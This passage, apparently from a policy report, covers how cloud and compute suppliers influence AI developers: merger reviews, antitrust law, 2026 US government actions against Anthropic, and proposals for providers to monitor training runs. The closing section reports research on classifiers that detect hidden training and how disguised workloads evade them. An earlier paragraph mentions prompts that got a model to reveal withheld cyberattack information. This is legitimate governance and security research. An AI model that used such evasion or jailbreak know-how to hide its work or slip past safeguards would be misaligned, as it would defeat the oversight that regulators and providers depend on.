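| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Not material | No votes, no board seat, no dependency |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material since 2019 | No move up to control |

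Microsoft held less than 1% of Mistral, a French AI developer, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*. The CMA used the case to set out the principle that a contract to supply computing can by itself give the supplier material influence over a developer if it makes the developer dependent enough. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called this a very broad test.

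The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes several possible sources of Amazon's influence over Anthropic, including a right to consult with Anthropic's managers on important business questions. The CMA closed the case without deciding whether these amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's UK sales were under £70 million and it found no product in which the two companies had a 25% share. Its *Summary of phase 1 decision* also mentions a right that the full text blacks out. If someone tried to take over Anthropic, Anthropic had to tell Amazon first, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

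In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no seat on Anthropic's board, and other investors had similar rights to be consulted. The CMA also gave weight to Anthropic buying computing from Amazon as well as Google and raising money from several investors, apparently to avoid depending on a single supplier. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, but mostly on technical matters. The CMA added that a supplier can have material influence even without an exclusive contract, so having several suppliers does not guarantee a developer's independence.

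### Microsoft and OpenAI: too early, then too late

The CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for 15 months, starting in December 2023. OpenAI's board had recently dismissed Sam Altman and then taken him back, and the CMA opened the inquiry because Microsoft might have gained control of OpenAI by helping him return.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft did not control OpenAI during Sam Altman's dismissal and return as chief executive. The board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing the dismissal and had little direct contact with it afterwards. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's offer to hire him and his staff, but most of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to resign, and Microsoft had no decisive say over who joined the new board.

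Microsoft admitted during the review that it had material influence over OpenAI. It had held that influence since 2019, so the four-month limit for investigating it had long passed. The CMA chose not to investigate in 2019 because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft probably already had material influence and the new contracts had not changed that. By the time the partnership was important enough to investigate, the CMA could act only if Microsoft's influence had grown into control.

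The decision contains the best public evidence of how a landlord can use compute as leverage, even though officials blacked out most of the details. They found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its hold over computing. This had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In 2023 OpenAI also asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. (The other company built its product anyway, using OpenAI's API.)

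This account is less reassuring than the companies' own announcements. But the pressure officials describe was on OpenAI's business, and they note that OpenAI decided for itself which models to develop and what research to pursue. The CMA was looking for influence over commercial policy, so it might have missed some influence over research, though it read many internal documents.

OpenAI at first told officials that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. But in September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI had reason to play down Microsoft's power at first, and to stress it later, when it wanted better terms from Microsoft.

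Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new capacity in January 2025, six weeks before the CMA's decision. The CMA relied on this change when it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The law firm Macfarlanes raises the possibility that the companies changed their terms because of the review. If so, the CMA loosened Microsoft's hold without ordering anything, but OpenAI's shortage of chips would have been reason enough for the change. The CMA also stressed that ending the review did not mean it had found the partnership harmless to competition.

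### Later action in the United States and Europe

The US Justice Department came closest to breaking up one of these partnerships, during its case against Google over internet search. After a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly, the department proposed in November 2024 that Google should have to sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included Anthropic. It dropped the proposal in March 2025 because evidence from AI companies had convinced it that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of future ones. The department in effect accepted that an AI developer might be worse off without money from its competitor.

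The European Union did not treat Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger either. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 its regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the deal fell short of a takeover. The following month the European Commission said it was asking the companies whether their exclusivity clauses might harm competitors, an antitrust question that doesn't depend on whether one company controls the other. OpenAI and Microsoft have since removed most of those clauses themselves.

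Regulators in Britain and the EU have also looked at the cloud market as a whole. The CMA finished a long investigation of it in July 2025 and recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether their cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. Such rules could make it cheaper for a customer to leave a cloud provider, but they don't address what happens when the provider is also a competitor.

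### Can merger law reach a lease?

The contract gives SpaceX no stake in Anthropic, so most merger law doesn't apply. In the United States, the Clayton Act covers purchases of shares or assets. Courts have sometimes treated a long lease as a purchase of assets, but they are unlikely to do so for a service that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If a court did, the buyer would be Anthropic, because it gets the use of the machines, and the case would not address SpaceX's power over Anthropic.

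British law could apply more broadly. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a company can gain material influence over another without buying shares, if the other company depends on it economically. Anthropic might well count as dependent on SpaceX, since about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 probably went to SpaceX. SpaceX cites the exit clause as proof of its own independence, but the clause also gives SpaceX leverage over Anthropic.

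Anthropic probably also now meets the UK sales test, which it was too small to meet when the Amazon review ended. The threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's compute costs imply revenue of about $16 billion in the first half of 2026. If at least 1% of that came from the UK, Anthropic passed the threshold in those six months.

Still, the CMA would probably not object to the lease. To do so, it would have to expect a substantial loss of competition, and so far the lease has increased competition by giving Anthropic, Grok's competitor, more computing power. Any harm would come later, if SpaceX used its leverage to make Anthropic drop a product or raise a price. By then the four-month limit might well have passed, as it had for Microsoft and OpenAI.

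### Refusing to supply

Competition law also covers how companies behave after they sign a contract, whether or not either owns shares in the other. But in the United States a company is generally free to refuse customers, including competitors. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), reasoning that forcing a company to share what it has built could discourage investment.

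A narrow exception applies to monopolists. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It also refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the full retail price. The court held this illegal because the company had ended a profitable arrangement without a good business reason, apparently to hurt its competitor.

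An AI developer that stopped renting compute to a rival would look somewhat similar, since it too would be ending a profitable arrangement. But the law applies only to a company with monopoly power or a dangerous chance of getting it. SpaceX had fewer than a million GPUs by mid-2026, while Amazon was supplying more than a million chips to Anthropic alone. SpaceX could also give an ordinary business reason, that it wanted its machines back to train Grok. Anthropic would be better off relying on its contract than on antitrust law.

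The large cloud providers are more exposed to competition law. In January 2025 the CMA provisionally treated AI chips in the cloud as a separate market from ordinary cloud computing, and found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had strong positions in it. But it would be hard to show that any one of them dominates a market with three strong suppliers.

EU law is stricter towards dominant companies, but it too set a demanding test for refusals to supply competitors. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a competitor had to show that it could not do business without what it was refused. In February 2025 the EU's highest court limited this test in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for cars. A competitor doesn't have to meet the test if the dominant company built its platform for others to use as well as itself.

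Nobody seems to have tested this reasoning on rented chips. If it applied, a public cloud would face stricter treatment than a cluster like Colossus 1, which xAI built for its own models and rented out only later. A chip owner could also respond that it had no chips to spare, which is often true during a shortage and hard for outsiders to check.

### Exclusive contracts

Exclusive contracts break US antitrust law if they close off a large enough share of the market to competitors. Courts rarely object when that share is below about 30% or 40%. Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI is the obvious contract to test under this rule, because it stopped other cloud providers from selling to one of the biggest customers for AI chips and kept OpenAI from buying more chips elsewhere.

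In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a US federal court, alleging that it used its contract with OpenAI to restrict OpenAI's supply of compute and so kept ChatGPT's prices high. Their theory fits the CMA's finding that Microsoft could use compute to put pressure on OpenAI. But Microsoft shared in OpenAI's profits and revenue, so it would have lost money by limiting OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's shortage could simply have come from a lack of chips and power.

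No current contract seems as exclusive. SpaceX's published terms don't stop Anthropic or Google from renting elsewhere. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft discourage it from using other providers, though less strongly than an exclusive contract would. Those minimums make up about half of what Anthropic owes in the year after September 2026, so a competing cloud provider can still win a lot of its business.

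### What a landlord learns from its meters

SpaceX probably gets none of the research or revenue data that landlords received in the partnerships the FTC studied, but it can still learn a lot from how many chips a tenant uses and for how long. If a landlord sees a tenant run 100,000 accelerators continuously for 60 days, and estimates that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it can calculate that the tenant has used about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than three times the compute needed to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The landlord can guess that a large new model is coming, and time its own release or change its prices accordingly.

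US law does little to stop a company that rents computing power to a rival AI developer from learning about the rival through its usage. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law against cartels, requires an agreement between companies, and a provider that measures a customer's usage has not agreed with that customer to restrain competition. When competitors do agree to exchange information, courts usually weigh the likely effects and worry most about current prices and plans for future output. EU law can be stricter, since competitors may break it by sharing plans at a single meeting. For most customers, a contract clause forbidding the provider to pass usage data to its own AI researchers is probably better protection. Google's contract with SpaceX lets Google keep ownership of its data and models, but ownership alone does not stop SpaceX from seeing how many chips Google uses.

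The legal risk grows when a compute supplier has several customers that compete with each other, as SpaceX does with Google and Anthropic. If SpaceX told each company how much capacity the other had ordered for next year, the two could adjust their plans without speaking to each other. Courts can treat this as an agreement among the customers if the customers knew what the supplier was doing. There is no sign that SpaceX has shared such information.

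### Could safety monitoring break antitrust law?

An AI developer that monitors a rival renting its compute for safety reasons also collects some information that helps it compete, such as when the rival begins an unusually large training run. This is the main difficulty with asking one AI developer to monitor another.

A cloud provider faces the least antitrust risk when it acts alone. It can generally forbid dangerous uses in its contracts and drop customers that break those terms, because it can choose its customers. But if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to refuse a certain developer, they could face a claim that they had organised a boycott.

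AI developers that agreed to slow down together probably could not defend the agreement just by arguing that competition in AI is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978 from a professional society of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and claimed that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that antitrust law does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

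Shared safety standards are easier to defend if the people who write them are impartial. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 people to vote down a competing plastic product. The Supreme Court refused to shield Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, from antitrust liability. It said private standards can benefit consumers when experts judge products on their merits and procedures prevent people with a financial interest from biasing the outcome. An AI developer that rents compute to a competitor and decides alone whether the competitor's model is safe would have trouble meeting those conditions.

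In 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns, provided they did it properly. Such information is usually technical and differs from prices and business plans. The same reasoning should cover a company that rents out compute and warns a customer, or another cloud provider, about an attempt to steal a model. It applies less well to sharing information about a large training run, because the run's size and timing are business plans.

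Companies that rent out compute can reduce the risk by keeping their monitoring staff separate from their AI researchers, or by sending the data to an independent auditor or a government agency rather than to other developers. A law requiring the reports would help more, because the companies would be complying with it rather than making a private agreement. But it would protect only the conduct it required, so competitors that used the reports as an occasion to discuss release dates would still be at risk.

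Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to limit how much compute Microsoft may use if it develops AGI with OpenAI's technology, which resembles a safety rule. US courts often allow competitors to accept such a limit when a legitimate deal needs it, and Microsoft accepted this one in return for the right to use that technology. A similar limit between SpaceX and Anthropic would be harder to justify, because Anthropic is renting machines and SpaceX can supply them without restricting its own models.

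Holyoak's question about speech also applies to safety terms. A compute provider that is allowed to cut off a customer for harmful uses has to decide what counts as harmful, and it could include opinions it dislikes. Antitrust law offers little protection against this if the provider acts alone and the customer can find another supplier.

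## The US government's disputes with Anthropic and the part played by its cloud suppliers

A compute provider might also cut off a customer because a government wants it to. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told military contractors, including Anthropic's cloud suppliers, to stop doing business with the company. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models.

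### A ban on doing business with Anthropic

US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He warned that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

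Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Renting out computers is a commercial activity, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's post required all three to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defense One (2026) reported that Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called it "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" because Anthropic relies on such companies to train and host its models. Having several suppliers protects a developer if one of them stops doing business with it, but not if they all have the same powerful customer. SpaceX, which began renting machines to Anthropic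 in May, is also a military contractor.

The law Hegseth relied on doesn't authorize a ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code deals with the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or for commanding troops. It lets the secretary exclude a risky supplier from contracts for those systems. It therefore covers what Anthropic supplies to the Pentagon, directly or through a contractor, but not the compute that a contractor supplies to Anthropic. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher concluded in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) that such a ban exceeded the plain terms of the section. Anthropic took the same view in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the day of Hegseth's post.

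The formal designation, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower than the post. Legally, it kept Anthropic's products out of national security systems. But Hegseth had called his decision "final", and he doesn't seem to have withdrawn the wider ban.

### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft did

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all adopted the narrow reading of the designation within days. A Google spokesperson said the company understood that the designation did not stop it from "working with Anthropic on non-defense related projects" (*Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work*, 2026). Amazon said customers could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Defense Department. Microsoft told CNN that its lawyers had studied the designation and reached much the same conclusion.

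These statements are mainly about selling Claude to the companies' own customers. None mentions renting computers to Anthropic, though Google's and Microsoft's wording is broad enough to include it. Better evidence of the companies' willingness to rent to Anthropic came in April, when both Google and Amazon agreed to supply it with several more gigawatts. A court had blocked the ban by then, so the legal risk was lower than in early March, but there's no sign that any of the three companies withheld compute before the ruling either.

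Amazon carried out the narrower designation. On 10 March, it said it was helping customers move their Pentagon work from Claude to other models on its cloud (Lamba, 2026, *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*).

On the same day, Microsoft (2026) asked the court to suspend the designation for existing contracts. It complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given its contractors no time. It also warned that officials could read the rules as banning products that "merely use or make available" Anthropic's technology. On that reading, a cloud company might lose military business just for listing Claude among the models it offers. Microsoft added that working with a company labelled a threat to national security brought new risks and costs, and that the government might still try to ban commercial dealings with Anthropic, as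 Hegseth had said it would. The brief concerns Claude's use in Microsoft's products rather than the computing Microsoft sells to Anthropic.

Amazon serves more than 11,000 government agencies, according to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*, so it had a lot of business to lose. But it also had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and the law supported its position. The threat wasn't very credible in any case, because to carry it out the Pentagon would have had to give up three of its largest cloud suppliers at once.

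### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. It challenged the designation under Section 3252, along with the wider ban, in a federal trial court in California, and the designation under Section 4713 of Title 41 in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the first designation and Trump's ban on federal use of Claude while the case continued (CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond.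 Most important for companies that rent compute to Anthropic, she held that the ban on contractors, which she called a "secondary boycott", went beyond Hegseth's legal authority.

The government's conduct hurt its case. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. The morning after he signed the designation, the official who had written the memo justifying it emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". In that four-page memo, which came after Hegseth's post, the official warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. It also can't see the Pentagon's prompts. MeriTalk noted that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

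The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April three of them refused to suspend the second designation (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk) against judges interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. "Relatively contained" is fair if Anthropic loses only its defence work, but badly wrong if the designation could also make it lose its compute.

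On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument is hard to reconcile with the evidence in California, at least for models the Pentagon already has. It makes more sense for new models, because Anthropic trains them and might hide something that the Pentagon's tests would miss, though any other developer could do the same.

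On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and the court doesn't appear to have published a decision on the request since. For now, one designation is void and the other is in force. Contractors can't use Claude on defence contracts, but they can still rent computers to Anthropic.

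### The export-control order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, it disabled the models for everybody.

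Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department uses such "is-informed" letters to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. It often sends them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese companies, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

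The cloud companies acted because Anthropic asked them to. At 9:26 p.m., about four hours after Anthropic received the letter, Amazon posted a status notice, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), saying Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". Microsoft's coding platform, GitHub (2026), suspended Fable 5 the same day, "following Anthropic's announcement", and kept offering the other Claude models. Nothing suggests that either company received an order of its own, but they weren't entirely free to ignore the one sent to Anthropic, since export rules also forbid knowingly helping someone else break them.

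Both companies were acting as sellers of Claude. The government didn't ask them to take back any of the machines they rent to Anthropic, and Anthropic could still use them for its other models that night.

Amazon had played a larger part before the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites press reports that Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to give information on cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials on 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or because the White House asked. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it doesn't share the details.

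Amazon's large investment in Anthropic evidently didn't stop it from reporting the problem. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants compute suppliers to report problems, but Amazon didn't need to be a supplier to find this one, because its researchers prompted a model that was already on sale, as any customer could have done.

The seriousness of the problem is disputed. Anthropic said the technique mostly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it revealed minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

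On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he also noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases for the models. Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. According to DW, Anthropic's commitments included actively looking for security risks and dealing with them.

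### Was the order legal?

Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this legal basis. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export. Users of Fable 5 send it text and get text back, and the model never leaves the data centre. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already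 have it.

A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew it less than three weeks after sending it. Even a strong case would have been hard to bring, because the export-control statute exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the law that normally governs court review of federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers.

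Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Three ways to reach a developer

| Route | Speed | Legal basis | Scope for appeal | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the developer | About four hours in June | Export controls, stretched to cover remote use | Narrow in court, so the developer negotiates | Serious if the order stays private |
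| Order to the landlord | Minutes for one supplier, longer for all | Unclear when the tenant is American | The landlord can sue but may not want to | Serious, because it can stop all the tenant's work |
| Pressure on the landlord | Immediate if the landlord gives in | None | Good with proof of coercion, poor without | Greatest, because officials need not give reasons |

The June order worked quickly because Anthropic obeyed it. The company had employees, customers and a planned stock-market listing to protect, so the threat of penalties was enough to make it comply. A similar order would do less to stop a developer that had decided to defy the government or had lost control of its model.

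In those cases a government would want to go to the cloud supplier, which can suspend an account or cut the power without the developer's consent. But it would need to reach every supplier, because a developer like Anthropic can move work between them. Cutting off compute is also less targeted than the June order, which left Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models running. Amazon can remove a single model from its own sales platform, but it may not be able to tell which model is using which chips on a cluster that Anthropic runs for itself.

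It's also unclear what law a government would use. Export controls can apply to companies that rent compute to Chinese customers, but an American developer that trains a model in an American data centre isn't exporting anything. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can make a company fill government orders before others. They could in theory use this to take capacity away from Anthropic, though it would be an odd way to stop a dangerous training run.

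The company that receives an order usually has the best chance of challenging it, but a cloud supplier has weaker reasons to do so than the customer renting its compute. The supplier loses some rental income, but it may also gain from a competitor's trouble. Microsoft's brief in March shows that a supplier will sometimes speak up, though Microsoft was also defending its own products. Anthropic could sue over an order to Amazon because the order would harm it, but it might not get to see the order. The government never published its June letter to Anthropic, for example.

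The government can pressure a cloud supplier without issuing an order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered claims that a New York regulator had pressured insurance companies to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The court held unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf. An AI developer could make the same argument if its cloud supplier dropped it under government pressure, but it would have to prove the pressure. Anthropic won in California largely because Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment, and much of their motive, on social media. If Hegseth had instead privately called the chief executives of three cloud suppliers, Lin would have had much less evidence.

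### Enforcement or punishment

The June episode offers some support to people who want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI. Because only a handful of companies host and sell the leading models, the government was able to get two of the models withdrawn worldwide in an evening. If Anthropic had refused, officials could have turned to its cloud suppliers. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but it said the process used in June did not meet that standard.

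The support is limited, because the government didn't need the cloud suppliers. It gave its order to the developer, and would probably have had the same success with a developer that owned all its data centres.

The events of February are better evidence for the opposite worry, that shared suppliers expose a developer to punishment for its policies. Officials tried to use Anthropic's business partners against it, and a court found that they did so because the company had criticised them. If Anthropic had owned its data centres, it would have had less to fear from the ban, though it would still have needed chips and equipment from companies that also sell to the military. The attempt failed because Hegseth had chosen a law that didn't fit and the cloud suppliers' lawyers noticed.

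Outsiders can't settle whether the June order was also a punishment, because the letter is secret and there is no published standard. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Nolan reports that an official told Axios no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. Anthropic also wasn't the only developer affected. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But only Anthropic received an order, and officials gave it no written evidence of the flaw. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the motive was to get at Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

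The secrecy may also make cloud suppliers less useful as a source of warnings. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. They might become less open with their suppliers too, now that Amazon's findings have apparently led to a worldwide shutdown.

Officials who wanted to put pressure on Anthropic today could approach one more supplier, SpaceX, which leases computing capacity to it. From January, SpaceX can end the lease on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so if it did so as a favour to the Pentagon, Anthropic would have trouble proving it.

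## The proposal to make compute providers check on AI developers

In June 2026 the US government reportedly learned of a flaw in Fable 5 from Amazon, which rents computers to Anthropic and sells its models. Amazon had no duty to look for the flaw or report it. In 2024 Heim and colleagues had proposed such duties for large compute providers, which would have to check on the frontier developers they serve and tell the government about violations.

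One precedent is banks, which have to find out who their customers are, keep records, report suspicious payments and sometimes refuse to make them. Heim and colleagues think compute providers are well placed to do the same for AI, because few companies have enough chips to train a frontier model and each of them usually serves several developers. Providers could check only a few customers, since nearly all of them rent far too little compute to matter. The approach is more flexible than export controls on chips, because a provider can withdraw access it has already given.

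### The four roles

| Role | What the provider would do | What it needs | Does it have this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft and attack | Control of the building, hardware and network | Yes, but not enough to stop the best attackers |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and their use | Names, payment details, chips rented, hours used | Yes, for billing |
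| Verifier of type and amount | Check what kind of job ran and how large it was | Power use, network traffic, how busy each chip is | Mostly; only some providers collect chip-level data |
| Verifier of details | Check training data or safety tests | The customer's code and data | No |
| Enforcer against a customer | Suspend or limit an account | Control of access to the machines | Yes |
| Enforcer against one model | Stop that model and leave others running | Knowledge of which model runs where | No |

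Tenants probably object least to the provider's security role, since they want security anyway. Heim and colleagues judged that providers' usual measures, combined with good practice by customers, stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They want higher standards for any site that can train a frontier model.

A legal duty to keep records would change little in practice. It would mainly set how long providers keep them and when a government can ask for them. After an accident, investigators could use the records to work out who trained the model that caused it.

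As verifiers, providers would compare a developer's reports with what its machines did. If a developer said it had trained several small models, the provider could check that it hadn't trained a single large model instead. Providers would also verify who the customer is. They can partly do this from information they already hold, although a determined customer can fake much of it.

A provider could enforce the rules simply by refusing to rent out a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government. It could also slow a job down, pause it or close the account. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer loses access, and a way to appeal. They also keep enforcement separate from verification, so that a provider could act on a tip from the police, and a regulator could punish a violation without cutting off anyone's access to compute.

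### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a customer runs from how the machines behave, without reading the customer's code. It works because training and inference load the hardware differently. To produce a token for a user, a model makes one forward pass, in which numbers flow from its input to its output. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations. The computer then updates the parameters. (This is where the 6 × N operations per token in training come from: 2 × N for the forward pass and 4 × N for the backward pass.)

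A provider can start by looking at what the customer orders. A customer that rents tens of thousands of accelerators with a very fast network between them probably intends to train a large model. The provider can then check whether the chips stay busy throughout, how data moves between them, and whether the cluster exchanges much data with the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, which said they often already collect such data to improve their service. The researchers suggest that customers declare what they plan to run, that software check the declaration, and that staff follow up when the software's result is unclear.

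Some apparent clues to whether a workload is training or inference are unreliable. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models with low-precision numbers, which people sometimes assume are precise enough only for inference.

In 2024, the best evidence was a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on a set of academic computing jobs. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) described a classifier that told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It used nine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, taken every second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. When they disguised the hardest jobs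 in ways the classifier hadn't seen, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

The classifier flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training runs. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 were training runs, it would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 of the others. Most of its flags would be wrong, which is a good reason to investigate before reporting anything.

These readings also come from software that the machines' operator may control and could falsify. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single GPU. A classifier using the probe's readings distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on AI models absent from its training data. The methods tested for disguising the workload slowed training by 28% to 69%.

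A provider could also check the customer's declaration directly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current of a GPU doing permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of testing, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It can fail without warning if the original recording is corrupt, so it matters who makes it. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, separate monitors on 220,000 GPUs would raise about 25,000 an hour, so a provider would have to combine their readings.

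None of these experiments was close to the scale of a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters. A frontier run might be easier to recognise because it is larger and lasts longer, but nobody seems to have published a test at that scale.

Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate, even when nobody is hiding anything. Training that rewards a model's successes, for example, includes a lot of inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that compute governance focused on training because that was where models gained their capabilities. If running a model for longer on each task makes it more capable, a provider that looks only for training will miss the change. Providers could also look for unusual patterns of inference, but according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model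 gains* (2026), it's uncertain whether dangerous uses would stand out from ordinary heavy use.

### Counting operations

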